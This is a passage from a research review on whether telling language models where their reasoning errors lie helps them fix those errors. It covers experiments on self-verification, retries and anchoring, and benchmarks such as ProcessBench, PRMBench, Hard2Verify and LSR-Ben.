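| GPT-4 as its own verifier | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 plain samples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
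| Sound verifier, 25 plain samples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote of 15, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of detail in the feedback makes very little difference, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Three of the four types of puzzle fit this conclusion. In graph colouring, accuracy falls from 38% to 34% as the feedback gets fuller, but with 100 puzzles the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way. So the experiment doesn't show that more detail hurts, and it could have missed a moderate benefit.

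"Very little difference" is a poor description of the Blocksworld results, where GPT-4 was most capable to begin with. The first-error message beat the verdict by 27 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 39. If GPT-4 started from 40 solved puzzles in every condition, it went on to solve 20 of the other 60 with the verdict, 28 with 15 fresh samples, 43 with all errors listed and 47 with the first error. With 25 samples, it was still 15 points below the first-error result.

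The structure of the puzzles may explain this. A Blocksworld plan runs in order, so all the moves before the first impossible one are legal. GPT-4 can keep those moves, much as backtracking keeps the steps before an error. A colouring has no such order, so the first clash is just the first one the program finds, and changing either colour may cause another clash elsewhere. In Game of 24, the message contains no location, only a value that the model could have worked out itself.

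Mystery Blocksworld has the same ordered plans and the same kind of message as Blocksworld, but GPT-4 scored only 8% with the first-error message and 10% with the verdict. It solved only 4% of these puzzles on its first attempt. Identifying the move that fails doesn't help much if the model can seldom replace it with a good one. An error location therefore seems to help when the solution has an order and the model is reasonably good at single steps, although two versions of one puzzle are weak evidence for a general rule.

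Fresh samples also need shorter prompts, because a feedback prompt carries the whole history and grows every round. This let Stechly and colleagues go from 15 samples to 25, and with 25, sampling beat every form of feedback outside Blocksworld. Without the verifier, though, the extra samples helped little, since a majority vote among 15 answers did about as well as a single attempt.

### GPT-4 as its own verifier

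In another condition, GPT-4 judged its own answers (self-verification). When it rejected an answer, it wrote a critique and tried again. Accuracy fell in three of the four puzzles but rose from 40% to 55% in Blocksworld, five points below the result with a sound verdict.

Stechly and colleagues also tested the judgements separately, on solutions that the program had already marked as right or wrong:

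| Puzzle | Wrong answers that GPT-4 flagged (recall) | Right answers that GPT-4 accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 89.6% of 3,071 | 79.3% of 1,029 |
| Graph colouring | 93.5% of 382 | 4.2% of 118 |
| Blocksworld | 81.4% of 345 | 84.5% of 155 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% of 397 | 2.9% of 103 |

GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct colourings. A loop with such a checker throws right answers away, runs until it has no rounds left and returns whatever came last, which is how 16% became 2%. The overall accuracy of its judgements hides this. It was 72.4% in graph colouring, where a checker that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. (For Blocksworld the paper gives an accuracy of 71.8%, but the 88 mistakes that it counts in 500 judgements would make it 82.4%.)

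The critiques were poor too. In graph colouring, they cited connections that did not exist and often missed the real clash. In Game of 24, GPT-4 correctly evaluated 81.6% of the expressions that equalled 24 but marked only 79.1% as right, so it rejected some answers even after calculating them correctly.

### When the failed attempt gets in the way

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 60% with the bare verdict and 68% with 15 fresh samples. The gap could be chance, or it could be because GPT-4 saw its failed plans only in the verdict condition.

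Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested how feedback affects retries by small Qwen programming models on 378 short Python tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more tries under one of four conditions. In the first, it received only the original task. In the other three, it received its failed program with either a notice that the program was incorrect, the test output (the failing input, the expected value and the actual one), or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

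| Model size (parameters) | Task only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Starting afresh was clearly better for the two smaller models. For the largest, it roughly tied with the written diagnosis, which scored 0.8 points higher but used two and a half times as much text. The test output never did significantly better than the notice. Verma attributes this to anchoring. When the models could see the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task.

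How much test output seems to help depends heavily on the comparison. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try, and test output appears to add 12 points to that, but eight blind retries add 18.

Verma found the same penalty in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, and found that it shrinks as models improve. The penalty for showing the failed program with only a notice that it failed was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the tasks at first and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Anchoring to a nearly right program does little harm, so these results may not carry over to much stronger models. They also don't measure the effect of giving an error location, because a failing test shows that the output is wrong for some input without identifying the faulty line.

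*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in six small models working as agents, which issue commands to software tools. Once a failed command and its error message were in the transcript, all six models became more likely to write the same command again. Most of the effect came from having the command there to copy, regardless of the message's content. In a separate test on program repair, Python error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, so the models can sometimes use such messages.

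Some error messages may be hard for a model to use. In *FMC* (2025), a model translated competition problems into the formal language of a proof checker. When it retried the rejected translations, 4 passed with the checker's error messages and 3 passed without them. Feedback on whether a translation still matched the meaning of the original problem worked much better, raising overall accuracy by about 10.5 points. The paper gives two possible reasons why the error messages helped so little: the model could not interpret the checker's structured messages, or the few problems that failed the checker were badly posed to begin with.

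Backtracking removes the bad step so that the model doesn't anchor to it, whereas telling the model "step 2 is wrong" leaves step 2 in its context. Evidence for one method therefore doesn't necessarily support the other, even though both use the same label for the error's location.

### Explanations written with the answer in view

If a model fails because the feedback lacks detail, a good explanation should fix that. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback under close to ideal conditions. After each wrong answer, a solver model received feedback and tried again, up to ten times, with its earlier attempts in view. The process stopped early if its answer matched the known one.

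The study compared three types of feedback. The simplest was only a verdict on whether the answer was correct. For the second, the solver model was given the correct answer, along with a worked solution if the dataset had one, and had to explain what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. For the richest, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation from the same material. A program masked the final answer wherever an explanation revealed it.

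The team ran this comparison on three Llama models, and GPT-4.1 mini's explanations worked best. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, they beat the verdict by 26.7 points (eight problems) for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick and by 33.3 points (ten problems) for Llama 4 Scout. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, the gains were 6.6, 10.6 and 13.1 points.

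The GPQA scores also show that the models used the verdict poorly. A solver that never chose the same option twice would need at most three retries to get every question right. Llama 4 Maverick had ten retries and finished at 85.9%. On other multiple-choice sets, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that models kept choosing one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

Models given explanations also fell short of what the team calls target accuracy, the score of an ideal solver that used all the feedback it received. Their accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. After ten rounds, even the best models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long reasoning trace before its answer, were 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

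To find out why, the team had another model, o4-mini, classify by cause the problems that the two Claude versions still got wrong. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the dataset and the version, to resistance to feedback, where the solver failed to take in clear and accurate guidance, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Two people who labelled a sample of the errors agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

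"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, since it could equally describe a solver that ignores good advice or one that tries to follow it and can't. On five-digit multiplication under hexadecimal rules, no model got above 20% in ten rounds, although both Claude versions came close to 100% on ordinary multiplication. That looks more like a missing skill than ignored advice. The paper also gives shares without counts, and some of the groups must be small. For one version of Claude on GPQA, it reports a split of 85.7% to 14.3%, which is what six problems against one would produce.

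One of the paper's examples of resistance is also odd, because the answer key may well be wrong. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work. GPT-4.1 mini hinted that it was some other crop, but Scout stayed with wheat. Most histories of the Green Revolution would support that answer.

A better-supported finding is that feedback rarely helps a model fix errors it is confident about. The team sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how much they varied in meaning. After feedback, the model fixed 40% to 80% of its errors when the answers varied a lot, but almost none when nearly all of them agreed. The solvers replied "yes" more than 95% of the time when asked whether they understood the feedback, so that reply doesn't predict what they do next. In one test, forcing variety by drawing 25 answers per round and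 discarding any the model had already tried raised accuracy, but it stayed below the target.

The most detailed feedback in this experiment includes far more than the error's location. In the paper's example, someone starts with 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then 2 more, and the solver subtracts the 2 from 58. The feedback is that it should subtract 2 from 35, so the solver has only that simple subtraction left to do. No condition gave only the number of the faulty step, and none let the solver start again without its failed attempts. The gain of 27 to 33 points on AIME therefore shows how much a near-complete explanation adds to a verdict, and the location alone would presumably add less.

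Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, come closer to measuring separately how much each level of feedback helps. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had another model plant one error in each, for example by reversing a condition in code. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers. A stronger model judged whether they had fixed the planted error, and its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

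| Planted errors that the model fixed | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, only a request to improve | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "It is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Every level of feedback helped both models, and the weaker one, Qwen3-8B, gained more at each level. Its largest step, 15 points, came from adding the fix to a description of the problem, which suggests that finding the error was only part of its difficulty. Gemini had less to gain because it noticed and fixed most of the errors without help. But these errors were planted in otherwise good answers. A model's own mistakes may be harder to fix, since whatever caused them is still present when the model checks its work.

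*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studies a model that plays puzzle games. When the model had misread evidence in its own tool output, a note stating the fact it had missed made a good next step more likely, but five sentences of advice to check its work did not. The benefit disappeared over whole games, where a package of such notes and other aids moved the average score from 18.84 to 19.19, well within the margin of error.

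### Complete feedback on a simpler kind of task

GPT-4.1 mini's explanations are sometimes wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of the plateau in *Feedback Friction* is due to the solver. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by using tasks where a program can list every remaining error. The tasks test whether a model can meet constraints on text, not whether it can reason. For example, a model might have to write a passage of exactly 120 words that contains certain phrases, put given words in given positions, or write a set number of sentences without using forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every violation, with details such as the current word count and how many words to add or cut. The model could revise its draft up to eight times.

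They ran 19 models on 480 cases for each of three families of constraints. Average success across the families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B (75.8%) outperformed both Llama 3.1 70B (72.6%) and Qwen3 32B (56.0%).

The gaps between models come from revising rather than from better first drafts. On the exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements 5.2% of the time in its first draft, 63.0% after two revisions and 99.6% after eight. Llama 3.1 8B went from 3.5% to 79.4% and Qwen3 32B from 0.8% to 30.0%. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models, with 9 to 14 billion parameters, revised the same drafts, Llama finished 42 to 77 percentage points ahead.

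Some models hardly reacted to the numbers in the feedback. One version of Qwen3 typically left its word count unchanged whether the feedback was to cut ten words or add twenty. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the model family, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one.

Anchoring on earlier drafts is a plausible cause of repetition, so Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs in which two models had started to repeat themselves and deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, keeping only the current draft and the latest report. On exact-length tasks, this raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, since a new draft can still be wrong. On the other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

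GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that failing to act on feedback is not inherent to language models. It doesn't show whether newer models would also get past the plateau that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found, because feedback such as "Add twelve words" is nearly an instruction, which the model can follow without redoing a chain of inferences. The experiment also had no condition with less detailed feedback, so it measures how well models use complete information but not how much of it they need.

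### Locations and critiques that come from a model

Outside experiments, a model often has to supply the error's location too. Li tested three older chat models and showed that a model's ability to detect errors can differ from its ability to fix them. Li also gave each model a hint, generated by that same model, about where its error was.

| Model | Errors fixed without a hint | Errors fixed with its own location hint | Errors fixed over up to three rounds of checking and re-solving |
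|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 26 of 168 (15.5%) | 114 of 168 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 19 of 148 (12.8%) | 90 of 148 (60.8%) |
| DeepSeek | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |

The abstract states that location hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek fixed three more errors with them. With only 30 errors, that difference is too small to show whether the hints helped or hurt. The harm to the other two models is large and probably real. Wrong hints are the most likely cause, since a model told that its mistake is in step 4 when it is in step 2 will rework sound steps and keep the faulty one. Li offers this explanation and anchoring as possibilities. He doesn't report how often the hints were right, so the result is a reason to be wary of unreliable hints but doesn't show how correct ones would have affected the models.

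For GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, extra rounds helped far more than the hints did. Li suggests that DeepSeek gained so little because stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, which nobody checked by hand, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were in calculation, while 77% of DeepSeek's were in logic or problem setup. If Li is right, this limits how much knowing an error's location can help, because a model that misreads the question goes wrong near the start of the trace and leaves few correct steps to keep.

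More capable critics may do better. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) used models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family as both solver and critic, without showing the critic the correct answer. Critiquing individual steps led to higher scores than critiquing the final answer, by 8.5 points on GPQA, 10 on AIME 2025 (three problems) and 12.1 on a programming benchmark. An advantage for step-level critique is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run, and Chen reports step-level critique at whichever number of rounds scored best. On GPQA, the model scored 92.8% with no critique, 87.9% after one round of step-level critique and 94.9% after four.

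### When a location beats another try

None of these experiments tests whether telling a model only which step is wrong works better than having it start again, with the same number of attempts and the same verifier. Tyen and colleagues repaired 18% to 44% of wrong answers by backtracking, but they compared this with cutting the reasoning at a random step, not with starting again.

Suppose a solution has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *s*, independently of the others. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. If the first *m* steps are sound and the model restarts from there, it has only *n* − *m* steps left to get right, so it succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The location multiplies the chance of success on each try by 1/*s*ᵐ. With *s* at 90%, the chance of at least one success is:

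| Steps | First error | One try: fresh / from clean prefix | Three tries | Fifteen tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Step 2 | 59% / 66% | 93% / 96% | over 99% / over 99% |
| 25 | Step 2 | 7% / 8% | 20% / 22% | 67% / 71% |
| 25 | Step 13 | 7% / 25% | 20% / 59% | 67% / 99% |

Knowing an error's location barely helps when the trace is short or the error comes early, if a verifier and a few retries are available. It helps when a long stretch of correct work comes before the error, especially if each attempt takes a lot of compute. The Blocksworld result is broadly consistent with this, since the first-error message let GPT-4 keep the legal part of a plan. But that message also named the violated condition, so part of the 27-point gain may come from the explanation.

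Real errors are not independent, which usually makes knowing an error's location less useful. If one step is much harder than the others, a model that restarts from the correct steps before the error faces the same hard step as a model that starts over, so the location saves only the easy work. This probably applies to the confident errors in *Feedback Friction*, where the model gave the same answer nearly every time. Neither a step number nor another sample is likely to help much with such errors. The model needs to learn what it got wrong, although even explanations seldom changed a confident answer in that experiment.

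The comparison also assumes that a sound verifier can pick out the right attempt. Without one, fresh samples lose most of their value, as the majority votes in Stechly and colleagues' experiment show. An error location then becomes more attractive, even for short traces, but it has to be correct, and it can't confirm that the retry worked.

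## Larger datasets of located errors and how models scored on them

BIG-Bench Mistake covers five puzzle tasks whose steps almost anyone can check, and all its traces come from a single model. Testing whether models can locate errors in harder work requires traces from many models, problems where a wrong step is easy to miss, and annotators who know the subject. Since late 2024, several groups have built such datasets, first for competition mathematics and then for proofs, science and logic.

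### ProcessBench

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team published ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The set contains 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, 1,000 to competition problems from MATH, and 1,000 each to problems from two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

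Some of these models started a new line after every short phrase and others only after a long paragraph. Since an error's label depends on where the line breaks fall, the team had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, re-divide all the solutions into logically complete steps. Qwen changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer changed.

A checker receives the problem and the solution's steps, numbered from 0, and must return the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if there is none. A step is faulty if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid conclusion or a misused concept, or if it omits a condition or justification that the solution needs.

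One problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model reasoned roughly as follows:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The label is 2. Symmetry about 180° means cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives cos 152° and the right answer, 152. Step 3 comes after the first error, so it has no label in the dataset.

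### Two kinds of checker

Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of model. A process reward model gives each step a score or a right-or-wrong label. If it gives scores, a program picks the first step that scores below a threshold as the error's location. A critic model is an ordinary language model prompted to review the solution step by step and finish with a step number. Unlike the process reward models in this test, it can reason in writing before giving a step number.

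The table shows some of the original F1 scores, which balance accuracy on faulty and fault-free solutions. They are now history.

| Model, December 2024 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Process reward models* | | | | | |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
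| *Critic models* | | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two best critics, o1-mini from OpenAI and QwQ from Alibaba, were early reasoning models. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located 74.8% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions. Llama 3.3 accepted almost as many error-free solutions (90.5%) but located only 28.2% of the errors.

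QwQ's score depended heavily on voting. Each open critic answered eight times, and its most common answer was scored. When QwQ answered only once, always choosing its most likely next word, its average fell from 71.5 to about 49. The same change lowered Qwen2.5 72B's score by about 3 points. GPT-4o answered only once, so QwQ's lead over it doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison.

On GSM8K, the Skywork process reward model scored slightly higher than the one trained on PRM800K, but on Omni-MATH it scored less than half as much. The team had tuned Skywork's threshold on GSM8K, but that doesn't explain the gap, because using the best possible threshold for Omni-MATH raised its score there only from 21.0 to 23.1.

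Zheng and colleagues blame how developers usually produced training labels. Human step labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd had a model continue from each step many times and labelled the step by how often it reached the known answer. In the shopping problem, a model continuing from "6 × 5 = 35" might notice the slip and still reach the correct answer, 8, so the faulty step would look good. On a hard problem, a weak model might fail even from a sound step, making that step look bad. The labels therefore depend on the model that continues the solution and become less reliable as problems get harder.

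The process reward model trained on PRM800K learned from human labels instead, and its scores dropped much less on hard problems. Both this model and Skywork's started from Qwen2.5-Math models, so the labels are a likely reason for the difference, though the two models may differ in other ways.

### Where the experts disagreed

ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an examination for the job. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, until three had given the same label. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because five annotators had not produced three matching labels.

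| Source of problems | Faulty / fault-free solutions | First three experts agreed: faulty | First three experts agreed: fault-free | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 / 193 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 / 406 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 / 339 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 / 241 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts had more ways to disagree about a faulty solution, because they could all think it was wrong but choose different steps. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts chose the same step in less than half of the faulty solutions, even though they had a reference solution. These percentages exclude solutions that the team discarded. Across the whole dataset, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions the team kept, or about 46% of all the solutions they read.

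The agreement figures also give a rough estimate of how an individual expert would score. When three experts outvote one, a quarter of the labels for that solution differ from the final one, and when three outvote two, 40% do. The average expert label therefore matched the final one for about 83% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 74.8% for o1-mini. Over all four collections, the average expert would have an F1 of about 91, only 3 points above o1-mini. This overstates the experts' performance, because their own votes helped decide the final labels. A model that scored well above 91 would be agreeing with the majority more often than the average expert did, so this benchmark can measure little further improvement.

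Discarding disputed solutions made the labels more reliable but probably made the test easier than real checking, where nobody removes the difficult cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions could bias the selection of problems and that some remaining labels may be wrong, especially on harder problems.

### Right answers with faulty steps

The last column of the table covers solutions with correct final answers. Of these, 7 of 200 on GSM8K and 259 of 500 on Omni-MATH contained a faulty step. A program that checks only the final answer would accept them all, and training that rewards only correct answers would also reward the faulty steps.

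The 51.8% comes from solutions by open models of 2024, so it is not an estimate for current models. Zheng and colleagues also tried not to draw too many solutions from the strongest or weakest of these models. An omitted justification counts as a fault too, so some of these solutions may have been incomplete rather than mistaken. The rise from GSM8K to Omni-MATH is better supported, because the team found higher rates on harder problems for every model that wrote solutions.

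A faulty step can lead to a right answer if a later step repairs the damage, like the word-sorting trace that dropped *hypochlorite* and then put it back. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a process reward model that allows for this. For each step *t*, it estimates the chance α that the step breaks sound reasoning and the chance β that it repairs broken reasoning. The probability *p* that the reasoning is sound then changes to

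*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)βₜ

Suppose *p* is 0.95 before the step that drops the word, and that step has α = 0.9 and β = 0. The score falls to about 0.1. If the next step has α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, the score climbs back to about 0.8. The dip shows where the error is, even though the answer is probably right, as the final score indicates. Human labels that stop at the first error contain no information about later repairs, so Gan and colleagues also trained their model on whether complete solutions reached the right answer.

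### Scores on ProcessBench in 2025 and 2026

The best later scores on the original measure are close to o1-mini's but not above it. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer critics with extended reasoning switched on. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. These models are much stronger at mathematics than o1-mini, so they are probably not worse at finding mistakes in solutions from 2024. Different test conditions explain part of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 in the original test, which used eight votes, but 52.6 in *LSR-Ben*, which averaged three runs without voting. That difference of about 5 points is larger than the gap between Gemini and o1-mini.

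Process reward models have improved considerably. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, whose developers combined labels from continuations with the judgements of a language model, reached 78.3. *GPRM*, by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), describes a more recent model that writes an analysis before judging each step. Most process reward models judge a step only from what precedes it, but GPRM also uses the steps that follow and its own earlier verdicts. In the team's analysis, a version without access to the later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% with access. The larger of GPRM's two versions, with 14 billion parameters, scored 75.8 on ProcessBench. The abstract reports a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but in the team's own results another process reward model, GenPRM-7B, scored 74.3, only 1.5 points lower.

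Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, also measured how far off the wrong locations were. They scored each model's answers once for the exact step, once with neighbouring steps accepted, and once only for whether the model noticed that something was wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the judgements divide like this:

| Judgement by gpt-oss-120b on ProcessBench | Share |
|---|---|
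| Correct, including the exact step | 84.7% |
| Error noticed, location off by one step | 5.7% |
| Error noticed, location further off | 5.8% |
| Wrong about whether there was an error | 3.8% |

Three quarters of its mistakes were therefore about location alone. Wu and colleagues consider detection on ProcessBench nearly solved, partly because the models that wrote the solutions did no extended reasoning and made fairly elementary errors. Showing gpt-oss-120b the correct final answer did not help it find the step, and its exact-step F1 went from 80.3 to 78.8. (They compute F1 from precision and recall on the fault-free solutions, so these two figures aren't comparable with the others for ProcessBench.)

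### The right step for the wrong reason

A checker gets full credit for returning the right step number even if its explanation is wrong. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) give several examples. In one, the critic correctly flags step 2 of a handshake-counting problem but misunderstands the problem and changes the answer to 22, when the correct answer is 12.

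They therefore set a stricter test on ProcessBench, in which the critic must both locate the error and write a correction that leads to a valid solution. They relaxed the original test by also accepting a location one step away from the label, because an error can span two steps. In one problem about remainders, the solution identifies a wrong pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4, and either step could reasonably be labeled as the error.

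| F1 on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, location only | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| o1-mini, location and correction | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, location only | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, location and correction | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |

Scores fall slightly on the easier problems and by about half on the hardest, even though the rule about location is more generous. The two tests use different prompts and voting, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 44-point drop.

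Tang and colleagues present the stricter test as a way to check that the critic understands the mistake, but it also tests whether the critic can solve the problem. A critic could see why a step in an olympiad solution is invalid and still not know how to finish the proof. The low scores therefore don't measure how often o1-mini picked the right step for a wrong reason, but they suggest that, on hard mathematics, locating an error can be easier than correcting it. This is the reverse of the claim about simple puzzles in the 2023 paper's title.

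Other researchers deal with errors that span several steps by separating where an error begins from where it becomes visible. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes PRO, a method for finding where an error began. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO located 68% to 81% of errors, depending on the model that ran it, while a rival method, PARC, located 58% to 78%.

### Planted errors of known types

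Unlike ProcessBench, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) classifies mistakes by type. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of fault, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a confident false statement. The dataset has 6,216 cases in nine categories, with 83,456 step labels. One category has no faults and tests whether a checker accepts several valid solutions to the same problem.

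The checker labels every step and is scored on all the labels rather than on a single location. People scored 83.8. The best model at publication, a Gemini 2 model with extended reasoning, scored 68.8, and GPRM has since scored 74.6.

PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faults, though they are not wrong. The 14 process reward models in the original test averaged 50.5 on redundant steps and 61.5 on statements that contradict known facts. A model may score low on redundancy only because its developers trained it to detect wrong steps.

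Planting errors takes little work, and the experimenter knows where each one is. But Song and colleagues checked only a tenth of their cases by hand, and about 8% of those failed the check on whether the change was correct and reasonable. When Tang and colleagues used planted errors to train critics, the errors a model invented were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. Song and colleagues asked for specific, subtler kinds of fault, which should help, but a planted contradiction may still be easier to spot than one a model produced by mistake.

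### Olympiad proofs by stronger models

By 2025 the best models could write much better solutions than those in ProcessBench. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of the resulting solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier one or lacked sufficient justification. Only 4 of the 72 labelled solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 had no faulty step.

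The team tested error location in two ways. In one, the model named the first faulty step directly, as in ProcessBench. In the other, the model labelled every step, and a program took the first step labelled wrong. The team also used these labels to judge the whole solution. The scores are F1 as Zheng and colleagues define it.

| Checker | Verdict on the whole solution | First error, named directly | First error, from step labels |
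|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| o3 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

GPT-5's verdict score is 20 points higher than its score for naming the first error, but the two scores come from different prompts. The gap is 14 points when both scores come from the same step labels, and this is the fairer measure of how much harder it is to locate an error than to detect one. Labelling every step helped most of the stronger checkers and hurt several weaker ones. Pandit and colleagues suggest that it makes a model check each step more closely, which helps only if the model can tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

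Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, found almost no errors here because it accepted nearly every step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Pandit and colleagues describe that as well below random guessing, which they assume is 50% accurate on both faulty and fault-free solutions. That figure is too high for faulty solutions, where a checker must also locate the error, so the model did poorly but still much better than random guessing. These solutions average about nine steps, and a checker that flipped a coin to decide whether there was an error and then picked a step at random would locate about 5% of the errors and have an F1 of about 10.

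### Science, logic and the direction of a miss

Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben, first released in May 2026, to test the same skill outside mathematics. It has 3,595 solutions by 15 models, divided about equally among nine fields. Four are sciences (physics, chemistry, biology and computer science), and five are kinds of logical reasoning, such as deduction and analogy. Three annotators, usually with a bachelor's degree, looked for the first error and recorded its type. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their labels, in up to two rounds. The team kept labels that at least two annotators supported and discarded about 15% of the solutions. That is half the discard rate of ProcessBench, but these annotators were not necessarily more reliable, because they had revised their labels after reading each other's reasons and only two labels had to match.

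The critics in this table used extended reasoning.

| F1 | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | Lowest field | Highest field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 | 50.1 (deduction) | 75.6 (induction) |
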